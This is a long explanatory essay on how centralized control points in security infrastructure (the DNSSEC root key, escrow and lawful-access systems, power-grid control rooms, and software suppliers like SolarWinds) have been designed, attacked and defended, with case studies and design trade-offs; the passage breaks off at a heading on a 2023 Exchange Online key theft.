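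The domain name system (DNS) translates internet names into numeric addresses. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds digital signatures that let a computer check that an answer wasn't forged. The signatures form a chain that ends at a single key, the root key signing key. Someone who secretly obtained this key could make false answers about any name pass the check, but would still have to deliver them to victims.

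Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps the key for its parent, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that these devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. About four times a year, staff and outsiders meet at one of the sites for a ceremony in which they use the key to sign the working keys that will protect the root zone for the next three months.

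IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside "crypto officers" to activate a device. Another seven people hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key. None of these people may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current holders from 17 countries.

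PTI still has physical custody of the whole key. In 2008 the US government published a more dispersed option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organizations would each have held a fragment. Currently, the officers' credentials stay in safe deposit boxes at the sites, and the operator has drilled such boxes open after two officers resigned. PTI's president writes in the slide deck *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) that the design is meant above all to prevent undetected access, because PTI can replace a key it knows to be compromised. Each ceremony therefore follows a published script, and PTI streams it live and posts the software and recordings.

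If each of seven officers had an independent 5 percent chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three would turn up about once in 170,000 ceremonies. In practice, the forty-first nearly failed for lack of people, because the pandemic stopped travel for nearly all the officers at once. They had been spread around the world to make collusion harder, which also made it difficult to bring them together. The fortieth ceremony, in February 2020, had already taken place four days late because the lock on a safe jammed and drilling the safe open took about 20 hours over two days.

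ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record four options for April, in order of preference:

- hold the ceremony as planned;
- use only the three officers who lived in the United States, with no margin for illness;
- let staff hold it in California without the officers present;
- stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to turn off their checks.

ICANN had to hold a key signing ceremony during the COVID-19 pandemic because, without new signatures, there would have been widespread DNS failures from July. Its board approved a plan a week before the ceremony. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four different ICANN staff members. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, seven people attended in person. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year.

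By the time of the ceremony, ICANN's own employees held enough credentials to activate the key. The officers watched by video and could interrupt, an auditor supervised, and anyone could follow the stream. These arrangements would have exposed misuse during the ceremony but could not have prevented it. Davies acknowledges that PTI had allowed for ceremonies without enough officers but had not clearly defined when they could take place. In any k-of-n scheme, an owner who can declare an emergency can also remove the need for approval, so a designer should settle in advance who may declare one, what evidence they need and how soon the normal rule returns.

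### Letting outsiders look for misuse

Certificate Transparency relies on exposure from the start. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from one of many certificate authorities. Any authority can issue a certificate for any site, so the system is only as secure as its weakest authority. In 2011 an intruder took over a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone then used the false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran.

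Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and major browsers reject certificates without signed receipts from the logs. Each log combines its entries into a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters or removes an old entry. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found one for google.com that the authority Symantec had issued without permission.

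Public certificate logs are useful only if somebody checks them. From early 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a DNS service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring missed them for more than a year.

A defense center has to keep its list of threats secret, but it could publish a log containing a fingerprint of every change to the list and every command it sends, and give the full text to an overseer such as NSIRA. Neither an intruder nor the owner could then secretly rewrite the log, although someone who controlled the center might still try to act without logging it. To prevent this, the sites' own equipment would have to refuse any command that lacked a receipt from the log, as browsers do with certificates.

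## Built-in access for police and intelligence agencies

Police and intelligence agencies protect the public partly by reading the communications of people they suspect. Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read communications or stored data that are otherwise protected. It turns a phone network or messaging service into a centralized system for collecting data, because it can reach every user, suspected or not. Governments and computer scientists have argued about exceptional access since the 1990s, and intruders have since broken into several systems that provide it.

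### How a phone company taps a call

Wiretapping once meant attaching a pair of crocodile clips to a telephone line. Today an agency brings the phone company a legal order, and an employee enters the target's number into the switch, the computer that connects calls. The switch then sends the agency a copy of each call while connecting it as usual. According to *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018), many early digital exchanges copied calls using their conference-calling function, in effect adding the police as a silent party. An agency may instead ask only for a log of the numbers a line dials (a pen register) or the numbers that call it (a trap and trace). A 1994 US law requires phone companies to build these abilities into their networks.

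The method works because the company itself can hear the call. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so a copy taken from the network is unreadable.

### How key escrow differs

Key escrow lets agencies read encrypted messages by having a third party keep a means of recovering the keys. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key, but gave up after opposition from industry and abroad. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that people most often suggest now. A program encrypts a message with a symmetric key, which both locks and unlocks it. The program then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, so that only the recipient's private key can recover it, and sends everything together. Under escrow, the program also encrypts the symmetric key with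 an escrow agent's public key. An agency that obtains the message can ask the agent to recover the symmetric key, then use it to read the message.

A wiretap at a telephone switch copies the calls on one line from the day someone activates it. An escrow key can decrypt every message ever encrypted to it, including messages recorded years earlier, without the help or knowledge of the company that runs the service.

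### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

Many of the fifteen computer scientists who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* had studied key escrow in 1997 and advised against it. The paper argues that the risks had grown since then, for four main reasons.

Built-in access makes software more complex, and every new feature can interact with others to create a flaw. Phone companies use similar equipment and can usually afford to maintain it, but a general mandate would involve hundreds of thousands of software developers. Police would mostly use the access in secret, which would make it harder to test. Even ordinary encryption software is hard to get right. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, came from one missing check that nobody noticed for two years. Deliberate weaknesses can also outlast the policy behind them. In 2015, researchers were still finding flaws that stemmed from American limits in the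 1990s on exporting strong encryption.

Someone must keep the escrow keys ready for use, and anyone who steals them gets the same access as the police. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that police need data too quickly for that. The root key of the domain name system leaves its safe about four times a year, on scheduled dates, whereas thousands of police forces might need an escrow key at any hour.

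**Loss of forward secrecy.** Many services now use forward secrecy, creating a new key for each session and destroying it afterward, so that someone who steals the current keys cannot read old traffic. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day and an intruder has its keys for 30 days before anyone notices. With forward secrecy, he can read at most 30 billion messages. If he instead steals an escrow key that has been in use for a year, he can also read any of the previous 365 billion that he or his government has recorded. Where modern encryption uses one key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it, an escrow agent who recovers that key can also forge messages, which would weaken their value as evidence.

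Abelson and colleagues consider jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle to built-in access. If the FBI holds a key, China and Russia will want one too, and German companies may prefer a product that gives the American government no access. A program could give different governments access depending on the user's location, but users can fake their location. Criminals could also buy software from a country that doesn't require access.

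The paper does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, and it criticizes law enforcement for never having specified a system to test. Its points about stored keys and forward secrecy apply mainly to escrow, while complexity and jurisdiction are problems for any broad mandate. Even if a system were perfectly secure, its lawful owner could still misuse it.

### The investigators' case

James Comey, then FBI director, argued in 2014 that it was safer to design access into a product from the start than to improvise it when the police arrived with a court order. The British Home Office, in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Home Office loses bid to keep Apple legal challenge private*, said that its targeted powers had saved lives and prevented terrorist plots, and that companies endangered the public when they alone decided to block investigations of terrorism or serious child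 abuse. The statement gave no figures. Still, a judge can authorize a search of a suspect's house, so it is reasonable to ask why a messaging company should be able to make the suspect's conversations inaccessible to any court.

Abelson and colleagues answer that earlier warnings proved wrong. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years at most 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. By 2015 the police could learn far more about suspects than before, for example from phone location records. The failed prediction is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that today's warnings are wrong, because far more people use end-to-end encryption now than in the 1990s.

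Levy and Robinson, who were technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, accept much of the technical criticism. They call a global key under government control "a catastrophically dumb solution". They also reject relying only on hacking suspects' devices, because governments would have to hoard software flaws that they should be reporting for repair. They propose six principles:

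- Authorities seek access only when they have a legitimate need, legal authorization and no less intrusive method.
- Investigators adapt their methods as technology changes.
- They do not expect to get everything every time.
- No government gets unrestricted access to user data, and a person at the company takes part in carrying out each request.
- The company does nothing fundamentally different from what it already does to run its business.
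- Experts can review the design, and the public can learn how often authorities use it.

One proposal would bring back the silent listener on a call. A messaging company usually controls the directory that phones use to look up which devices belong to a conversation. It could add a police device to a suspect's chat and suppress the usual notification. The messages would remain encrypted, but one more device could read them. This method requires no master key and need not expose messages sent before the police device joined.

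In May 2019, 47 companies, campaign groups and security experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, rejected the idea in an open letter. They objected that the company would have to alter its software to deceive its users, who could then no longer trust the app to show who was in a conversation. Levy and Robinson had partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that a company can already betray its users if it chooses. But a company without such a tool would first have to write and distribute the deceptive software. Once the tool exists, an intruder or dishonest employee may need only the account that operates it. WhatsApp and Apple have also built logs, much like Certificate Transparency, that let users' devices detect unexpected encryption keys. A silent participant would have to evade those checks, so the proposal would now interfere with a defense against other intruders.

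### Access to a seized phone

Access to phones that police have already seized is a narrower question than access to encrypted communication, and a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American think tank, found more common ground on it, though the group endorsed no particular design. It asked one side to stop insisting that nobody should look for a means of access, and the other to stop claiming that police cannot protect the public without access to everything. Levy and Robinson suspect that seized phones may be the harder engineering problem, because the manufacturer normally takes no part in encrypting an individual phone. A manufacturer that could unlock phones remotely would also need to recognize genuine requests from thousands of agencies and check that the agency making each request lawfully held the phone.

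*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes a decentralized way for police to unlock a phone. Several people or organizations, called custodians, must approve a request before the police can identify and locate a set of delegates. The police must then reach enough of the delegates' devices in person to gather what they need to unlock the phone. The process is deliberately laborious so that a government could not easily repeat it for a million phones. It might suit a murder investigation, but it would be too slow for a kidnapping in progress and too conspicuous for secret surveillance.

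A designer can compare these arrangements on the three counts. The table also includes cloud companies' ordinary practice of holding customers' keys and using them to answer warrants.

| Design | What an intruder gains by capturing it | Who could obstruct misuse by the state | What investigators can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap at a phone company's switch | Live calls of any customer on that switch | Company staff | Calls made after the order |
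| Escrow key held by one agency | Any message encrypted to the key, if he has a copy | Only people inside the agency | Past and future messages |
| Silent participant in a chat | New messages of any user he selects | Company staff, and users who notice the extra device | Future messages |
| Keys held by a cloud company | Any customer's stored data | Company staff | Stored data, including old files |
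| Split approval for seized phones | The contents of a phone he already has, if he also captures enough delegates | Custodians and delegates | The contents of one phone, slowly |
| End-to-end encryption with no built-in access | No readable messages from the center | No central access to misuse | Records of who contacted whom, and whatever they find on devices |

### Intruders in interception systems

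Vodafone Greece had bought a telephone switch from Ericsson without paying for the wiretapping feature, but an upgrade in 2003 installed it anyway. Because Vodafone had not ordered the feature, the company lacked the tools for auditing its use. In 2004–05, someone activated the feature and, according to Abelson and colleagues, listened for ten months to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. Vodafone discovered the wiretapping only when some text messages went astray. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that the culprits were still unknown.

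This is the clearest example of an intruder turning lawful access against the people it was supposed to protect. Installing the feature without its controls does not seem to be the only problem with mandated access, though auditing might have exposed the taps sooner. When the US National Security Agency tested switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one. At Telecom Italia, insiders apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, and controls against outsiders would have done little to stop them.

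**Juniper Networks** makes firewalls that businesses and governments use to encrypt links between their offices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney et al., 2016) describes two changes that unknown attackers made to the firewalls' software, which were disclosed in 2015. One let the attackers log in as administrators. The other altered a single value in the random-number generator, Dual EC, which let them decrypt traffic just by recording it.

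Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. From a secret number s, it calculates the point sQ, whose x-coordinate supplies the output, and the point sP, whose x-coordinate supplies the next secret. Someone who chooses Q can arrange to know a number d for which P = dQ. Since

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP,

that person can turn one output into the next secret and predict everything that follows, including encryption keys. For anyone else, finding d is practically impossible. The generator leaves a little of each output out, but an attacker can try the missing possibilities.

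The attackers replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. The trick also requires about 30 bytes of raw output, which the firewall was not supposed to reveal. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *on juniper backdoor* (2015) that a bug revealed this output in versions released both before and after the unauthorized change.

No law required Juniper to use this generator, so the case is only an analogy for mandated access. But it gives reason to doubt that a backdoor will stay useful only to its builder. Anyone who can edit the software can replace the builder's key with their own, and customers will see no difference.

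In a hack disclosed in 2024, a suspected Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications and broadband companies and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites a former official who said the intruders used SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to communicate with one another, for some early reconnaissance. That official and another said the intruders did not use SS7 to get in. An advisory by American and allied agencies in August 2025 described intruders of this kind exploiting known flaws that owners could have repaired in their routers and other network equipment.

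In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Chinese hackers had earlier broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find this out.

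The public record does not establish whether the Salt Typhoon intruders entered through the wiretapping equipment, whether they used it to listen to the politicians, or how many court orders they exposed. Phone companies would hold call records even without a wiretapping law, and unpatched routers would still put those records at risk. The breach is therefore good evidence that spies target interception data when they can reach it, but only weak evidence that mandated access let them in.

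On February 17, 2026, the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The unclassified system held pen-register and trap-and-trace results and personal details of people under investigation, according to the bureau's notice to Congress, quoted in Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System*. The intruder had used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get past the FBI's controls. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the bureau had classed the breach as a "major incident" by April.

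These accounts don't indicate that the intruder could order new taps. Any agency that collects evidence must store it, so forbidding exceptional access would not remove this risk. But the breach weakens the assumption that police would keep keys safe. An agency that cannot keep intruders out of its surveillance results would have to protect an escrow key better, because a stolen key could expose everyone.

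### American and European rules

In response to Salt Typhoon, the United States briefly tightened its rules for carriers. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, ruled that the 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling by two votes to one. The majority said the ruling had misread the law and carriers had voluntarily agreed to strengthen their security. Carriers must still be able to provide wiretaps, but the FCC no longer interprets the law as imposing a general duty to secure the networks that contain the wiretapping systems.

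In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for lawful access to data. The Commission promised a technical study in 2026 of ways to reach encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity, and planned new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. The roadmap does not require any company to build in access, and it is separate from the EU dispute over scanning on users' devices for images of child abuse. Abelson and colleagues had asked governments to present detailed technical requirements before legislating, and the study could at least give critics something specific to test.

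### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to provide data. The company may not disclose the notice. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one covering data on iCloud, its storage service. The order apparently concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so that Apple cannot read most of what they store. According to a later court filing, reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order applied to iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

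Within weeks Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain and told existing users that they would have to turn it off. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* notes that iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted there. But an ordinary iCloud backup can include the key to a user's stored messages, so the withdrawal affects messages as well as photographs and files. Apple says it has never built a back door or master key, but it now holds keys for British customers that it would not otherwise have, and they depend on it to protect those keys from intruders and improper requests.

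The dispute soon became international, as Abelson and colleagues had predicted. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* records that by October newspapers were reporting a second notice, aimed at British users. It also records that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, then dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

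For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed, which conflicted with Levy and Robinson's demand for transparency. They had also argued that the details of an access system would probably become public anyway, and that criminals would not simply abandon a service when that happened. The secrecy also limited outside scrutiny. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quoted a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Apple had said Britain allowed it to brief the Vice President and Attorney General but not Congress.

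On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received the notice, rejecting the government's argument that doing so would damage national security. The government replied that it never has direct access to a company's systems and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Outsiders cannot check that description because the notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has yet to decide how much of them it can reveal. It has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing on the claims in the first half of 2027.

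## Remote control of power grids

Breaking into a power company's control room lets an intruder cut off people's electricity, rather than listen to them as in a wiretapping system. The control room protects a region against overloads and equipment faults, and it handles data collection, decisions and commands for every substation it serves.

### How a control room runs many substations

Electricity crosses the country on high-voltage transmission lines and reaches homes through a lower-voltage distribution grid. Substations connect the lines and change the voltage. Each has circuit breakers, which are switches strong enough to interrupt the current in a line, and protective relays, which measure the current and open a breaker automatically when they detect a fault. Most substations have no staff. A small on-site computer, called a remote terminal unit, sends measurements to the control room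 and passes commands from the control room to the breakers. Dispatchers there see the network on their screens and can open or close a breaker many miles away.

Dispatchers routinely move load off a line that is close to its limit, or cut power to a line before a crew works on it. When a tree falls on a line, the relays disconnect it in a fraction of a second. The dispatcher sees which breakers have opened, isolates the damaged stretch and supplies most of the customers from another direction while a crew drives to the tree. This could not be planned from a single substation, because the new route depends on how heavily loaded the neighboring substations are. Remote control also saves driving. If thirty substations each needed a half-hour visit, five crews would take three hours to reach them all.

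### Ukraine, 2015: intruders at the dispatchers' screens

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders attacked three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another. They opened breakers by remote control and cut off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations. The American team that conducted the interviews could not independently review the technical evidence. The North American electricity industry's threat-sharing center (E-ISAC) and the security training company SANS had more evidence, including samples of the malicious software and some logs. Their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) treats the attack as confirmed.

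The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They began by emailing infected documents to office staff, then collected passwords until they could enter the control networks as if they were employees. The remote connections apparently required no second proof of identity. Each company used a different control system, so the intruders had to learn three of them, but they could use the controls built for the companies' own dispatchers without needing to find a flaw in any of the systems.

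The attackers also tried to delay repairs. They locked dispatchers out of their workstations, wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that recovering the workstations would not restore remote control. At least one company's call center received thousands of bogus calls, which kept customers from getting through.

One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, said it lost 30 substations for three hours. E-ISAC and SANS give a total of "at least 27" for all three companies, which must be too low, as they suspected. SecurityWeek reports that some outages lasted up to six hours. Power returned the same day because staff switched to manual operation, but CISA found the companies still operating under constraints two months later. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

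### Ukraine, 2016: software that gave the commands

On December 17, 2016, attackers cut the power at a single transmission substation in the Kyiv region. OT Security Notes (2026), a secondary source, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts for one hour, or roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption.

This time a program operated the breakers. Researchers call it Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, and *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malicious software to disrupt a grid semi-autonomously. According to the paper, the blackout was unimpressive compared with what the program could have done. A program can send commands to every site it can reach, while people can work only a limited number of screens at once. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an early analysis by the industrial-security company Dragos, concluded that the program's makers had designed it for reuse against grids in other countries.

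Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, later reassessed the attack and says in Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* that the attackers were trying to cause physical damage. After opening the breakers, the software deleted files that the operators needed for recovery and tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective relays. If it had disabled them and staff had hurried to restore power by hand, the lines would have been live without their automatic protection, and a fault could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. Slowik inferred the attackers' intent from the tools and the order in which they ran, which is reasonable evidence of a plan but not proof. This evidence suggests that attackers may anticipate the manual recovery that worked in 2015.

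### Poland, 2025: thirty sites without a captured control room

On December 29, 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, and a manufacturer. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, describes the attacks as purely destructive.

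The attackers entered the farms' substations through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. They found equipment from several makers that still had its factory passwords, and disabled it by corrupting its software, deleting its files or changing its settings. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid that day.

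Intruders had access to the large heat and power plant's systems for months. They stole administrators' accounts and used the plant's own central system for managing its computers to distribute a program that destroys files. Security software, also centrally managed, detected the program altering decoy files and halted it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. A modified version failed the same day, though the attackers did destroy data on at least one server's disks.

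In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that the attackers had also reached a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. They stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system, which halted generation there, while the wind and solar farms kept generating. The plant's operators restored it quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

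The attackers reached the heating plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. Any device on the network could contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that also had a factory password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, but found the same arrangement to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

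The plant's staff at first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. As a central body, it could detect something the staff had missed, and it needed only a report from the plant to do so without having control of the plant.

It is still unclear who was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* links the campaign to Sandworm, the Russian military-intelligence group that OT Security Notes blames for the 2016 attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped with those of a different group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The destructive software somewhat resembled Sandworm's, but not closely enough to identify who made it, and CERT Polska could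 not determine whether Sandworm took part.

### What central command added

| Attack | What the attackers used | Sites affected | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Dispatchers' remote controls at three companies | At least 30 substations | About 225,000 lost power, some for up to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Software that operated breakers | One transmission substation | About 200 megawatts lost for an hour |
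| Polish wind and solar farms | Exposed firewalls and factory passwords | At least 30 farms | None |
| Large Polish heat and power plant | The plant's system for managing its computers | One plant | None reported |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant | A distribution company's mobile network | One plant | None |

In 2015, intruders gained control of at least 30 substations by breaking into three companies, because each company had already connected its substations to one set of controls. The attackers in Poland had to get into each wind and solar farm separately. This separation protected the farms less than it should have, because every site used the same make of firewall. CERT Polska notes that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have opened many of them. The destruction inside the substations was also at least partly automated.

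Decentralization protects a group of sites only if each new site requires real effort from the attacker. The Ukrainian intruders spent more than six months on three companies, or about two months on each. At that rate, thirty sites with nothing in common would have taken the same team about five years. This estimate is crude, since a team can work on several targets at once, but it suggests how much protection the Polish farms lost by being so alike.

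The Polish wind farms could run without instructions from a control room, so losing their communications did not stop them. But the absence of blackouts is only limited evidence that decentralized control protects a grid. Other power stations can replace a wind farm's output, whereas a distribution substation may be the only route to its customers. The attackers also chose to wreck the farms' communications, and might have done more with the access they had.

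### Limiting what one account can command

E-ISAC and SANS recommend giving each dispatcher an "area of responsibility". One workstation might control only the breakers in the east of a region and another only those in the west. The limit can apply to the user's account, the workstation or both. If it applies to both, an intruder at the eastern workstation can't control any breakers with a western dispatcher's password, because no breaker is in both areas. If Kyivoblenergo had divided its 30 substations equally among six dispatchers, one captured workstation would have controlled five of them.

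Dispatchers sometimes need to control a wider area, for example when a storm crosses the whole region or a colleague falls ill. A second person could approve a temporary extension, preferably from a separate device. E-ISAC and SANS also suggest asking the operator to confirm commands, but an intruder who controls the operator's screen could presumably confirm them too. It would make sense to require outside approval only when someone tries to disconnect several substations in a short time, so that a dispatcher could still isolate a single fault immediately.

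The limits must also be difficult to change. If the system that checks dispatchers' passwords also stores which areas they can control, an intruder who takes over that system can give one account control of the whole region. E-ISAC and SANS predicted in March 2016 that attackers who met such limits might bypass the operators' software and send commands directly to the equipment. The Kyiv attackers used software to do much the same nine months later, although nothing suggests that they did so because of such limits. Because attackers can bypass limits in the control-room software, the substation should also check that each command comes from a machine with authority over that substation.

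### Separate credentials and varied equipment

The Polish attack was close to a natural experiment on passwords. At some farms, the computers that displayed the state of the substation had a common default password, and the attackers wiped them. At others, the computer had a different password, which the attackers tried and failed to break, and they left the machine undamaged. The number of such computers is not public, and the farms may have differed in other ways, but replacing a default password takes so little effort that designers hardly need better evidence to do it.

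Control-room accounts should also be separate from office accounts, since the intruders in Ukraine used stolen passwords to move from one network to the other. Remote connections should require a second proof of identity. The main drawback is having to manage hundreds of different passwords that crews may need in an emergency. Storing them all in one online vault would create another central target, so a company might instead give each regional crew only the passwords for its own sites.

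Varied equipment gave less protection than one might expect. Three different control systems did not protect the Ukrainian companies, and the attackers in Poland disabled controllers from two manufacturers because both had factory passwords. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* quotes American government advice that this weakness is "not limited to specific vendors" and that owners should require their suppliers to enforce password changes.

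Using equipment from different manufacturers forces the attacker to learn more. At the smaller heating plant, the attackers could not connect to one manufacturer's motor drives because they had misjudged how the drives were set up. But changing every factory password should come first, and a second manufacturer is worth the extra cost only if its equipment would not fail for the same reason as the first's.

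### Letting the site refuse

Protective relays already give substations some independence from the control room, because they act on local measurements without instructions from operators. Substations could also be designed to block commands that would energize a line grounded for repairs, or open a breaker when the remaining lines would then overload. They could block new software unless someone on site has approved it. Most of these safeguards would cause little disruption in normal operation, but a faulty one could obstruct a repair, so a crew on site needs a way to override it.

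The safeguard fails if an intruder can switch it off remotely, as the 2016 attackers tried to do with the relays, or if nobody enables it in the first place. Some of the controllers in the Polish farms could check that new software carried the manufacturer's digital signature, but none had the check enabled. Even if it had been, a flaw in the check could have let the attackers bypass it.

A substation's own checks cannot catch every harmful command. Opening one breaker is routine, so a check at each of the 30 substations that Kyivoblenergo lost might have accepted the command it received. Only a system that monitors commands to all the substations can detect that 30 are being disconnected together. Local checks are therefore best at preventing equipment damage, while a limit on how many substations can be disconnected at once does more to prevent a wide blackout.

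If a control center only needs to monitor equipment, its designer can remove its ability to send commands. CISA recommends hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and advises against relying on "read only" settings in software, which an intruder could change. Polish distribution companies had a less strict requirement that control messages pass through a simple serial link, which made it harder to attack a company's own network from a compromised farm. The owner of the wind farm through which attackers reached the smaller heating plant had followed this rule, but no rule covered the mobile router's management page, which the attackers used to get in. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat such private networks as no safer than the internet if they can't verify the security themselves, and to block connected devices from contacting one another unless they need to.

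These measures offer less protection against a government that orders its own grid company to black out a rebellious city. Authorized staff would send the command, and it might be safe for the equipment, so substations that block electrically unsafe commands might still carry it out. Dividing the region among dispatchers would add little protection, since they all answer to the same management. Requiring an independent grid regulator to approve large, deliberate disconnections would be a stronger obstacle, but dispatchers would still have to be free to cut supply at once when the grid was about to collapse. Because the government could falsely claim such an emergency, the company would also have to record the measurements behind each disconnection and give them to the regulator afterward.

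## Reliance on a few cloud and security companies

Intruders can reach a power company through its control room or through the companies that supply its email, login system and security software. The same few suppliers serve police forces, hospitals and defense ministries. These suppliers now do part of a nation's defense for three reasons.

Cloud and security companies run identity systems, which check employees' passwords and decide who may open which files. They also install security software on individual computers, where it has deep access and receives instructions from the supplier. Because they see attacks on customers in many countries, a company that spots a new attack on a bank in Brazil can block it at a hospital in Canada. Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) can do something similar for the country's government networks, but few governments could lawfully monitor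 so many foreign networks.

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers and software that a provider runs in its data centers, is concentrated among a few companies. Srinivas Mukkamala, who heads the security company Securin, writes that the three largest providers took roughly 67 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. He cites no source, but International Business Times Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* gives a similar figure of more than 62 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

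### SolarWinds, 2020: an intruder's code in a trusted update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Between March and June 2020, it released routine updates that contained an intruder's code. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders inserted their code while an automated system was assembling the company's program for release. They did not change the stored source code, so an engineer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. They had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months before they tested the method in October 2019.

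Many more customers received the code than were hacked. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that 18,000 of the company's 300,000 customers downloaded a tainted version. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. The US government counted slightly more, roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

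Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on a server without internet access, where the code could not contact the people controlling it. A customer can get much of that protection by blocking a monitoring server from every internet address it doesn't need. Most of the remaining customers seem to have escaped because the intruders were spies who wanted only certain targets. An attacker who wanted to wreck networks could have tried to use the same access against far more of them.

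SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. The comparison would still miss malicious code in the source code, because all three builds would include it.

### Exchange Online, 2023: a stolen signing key

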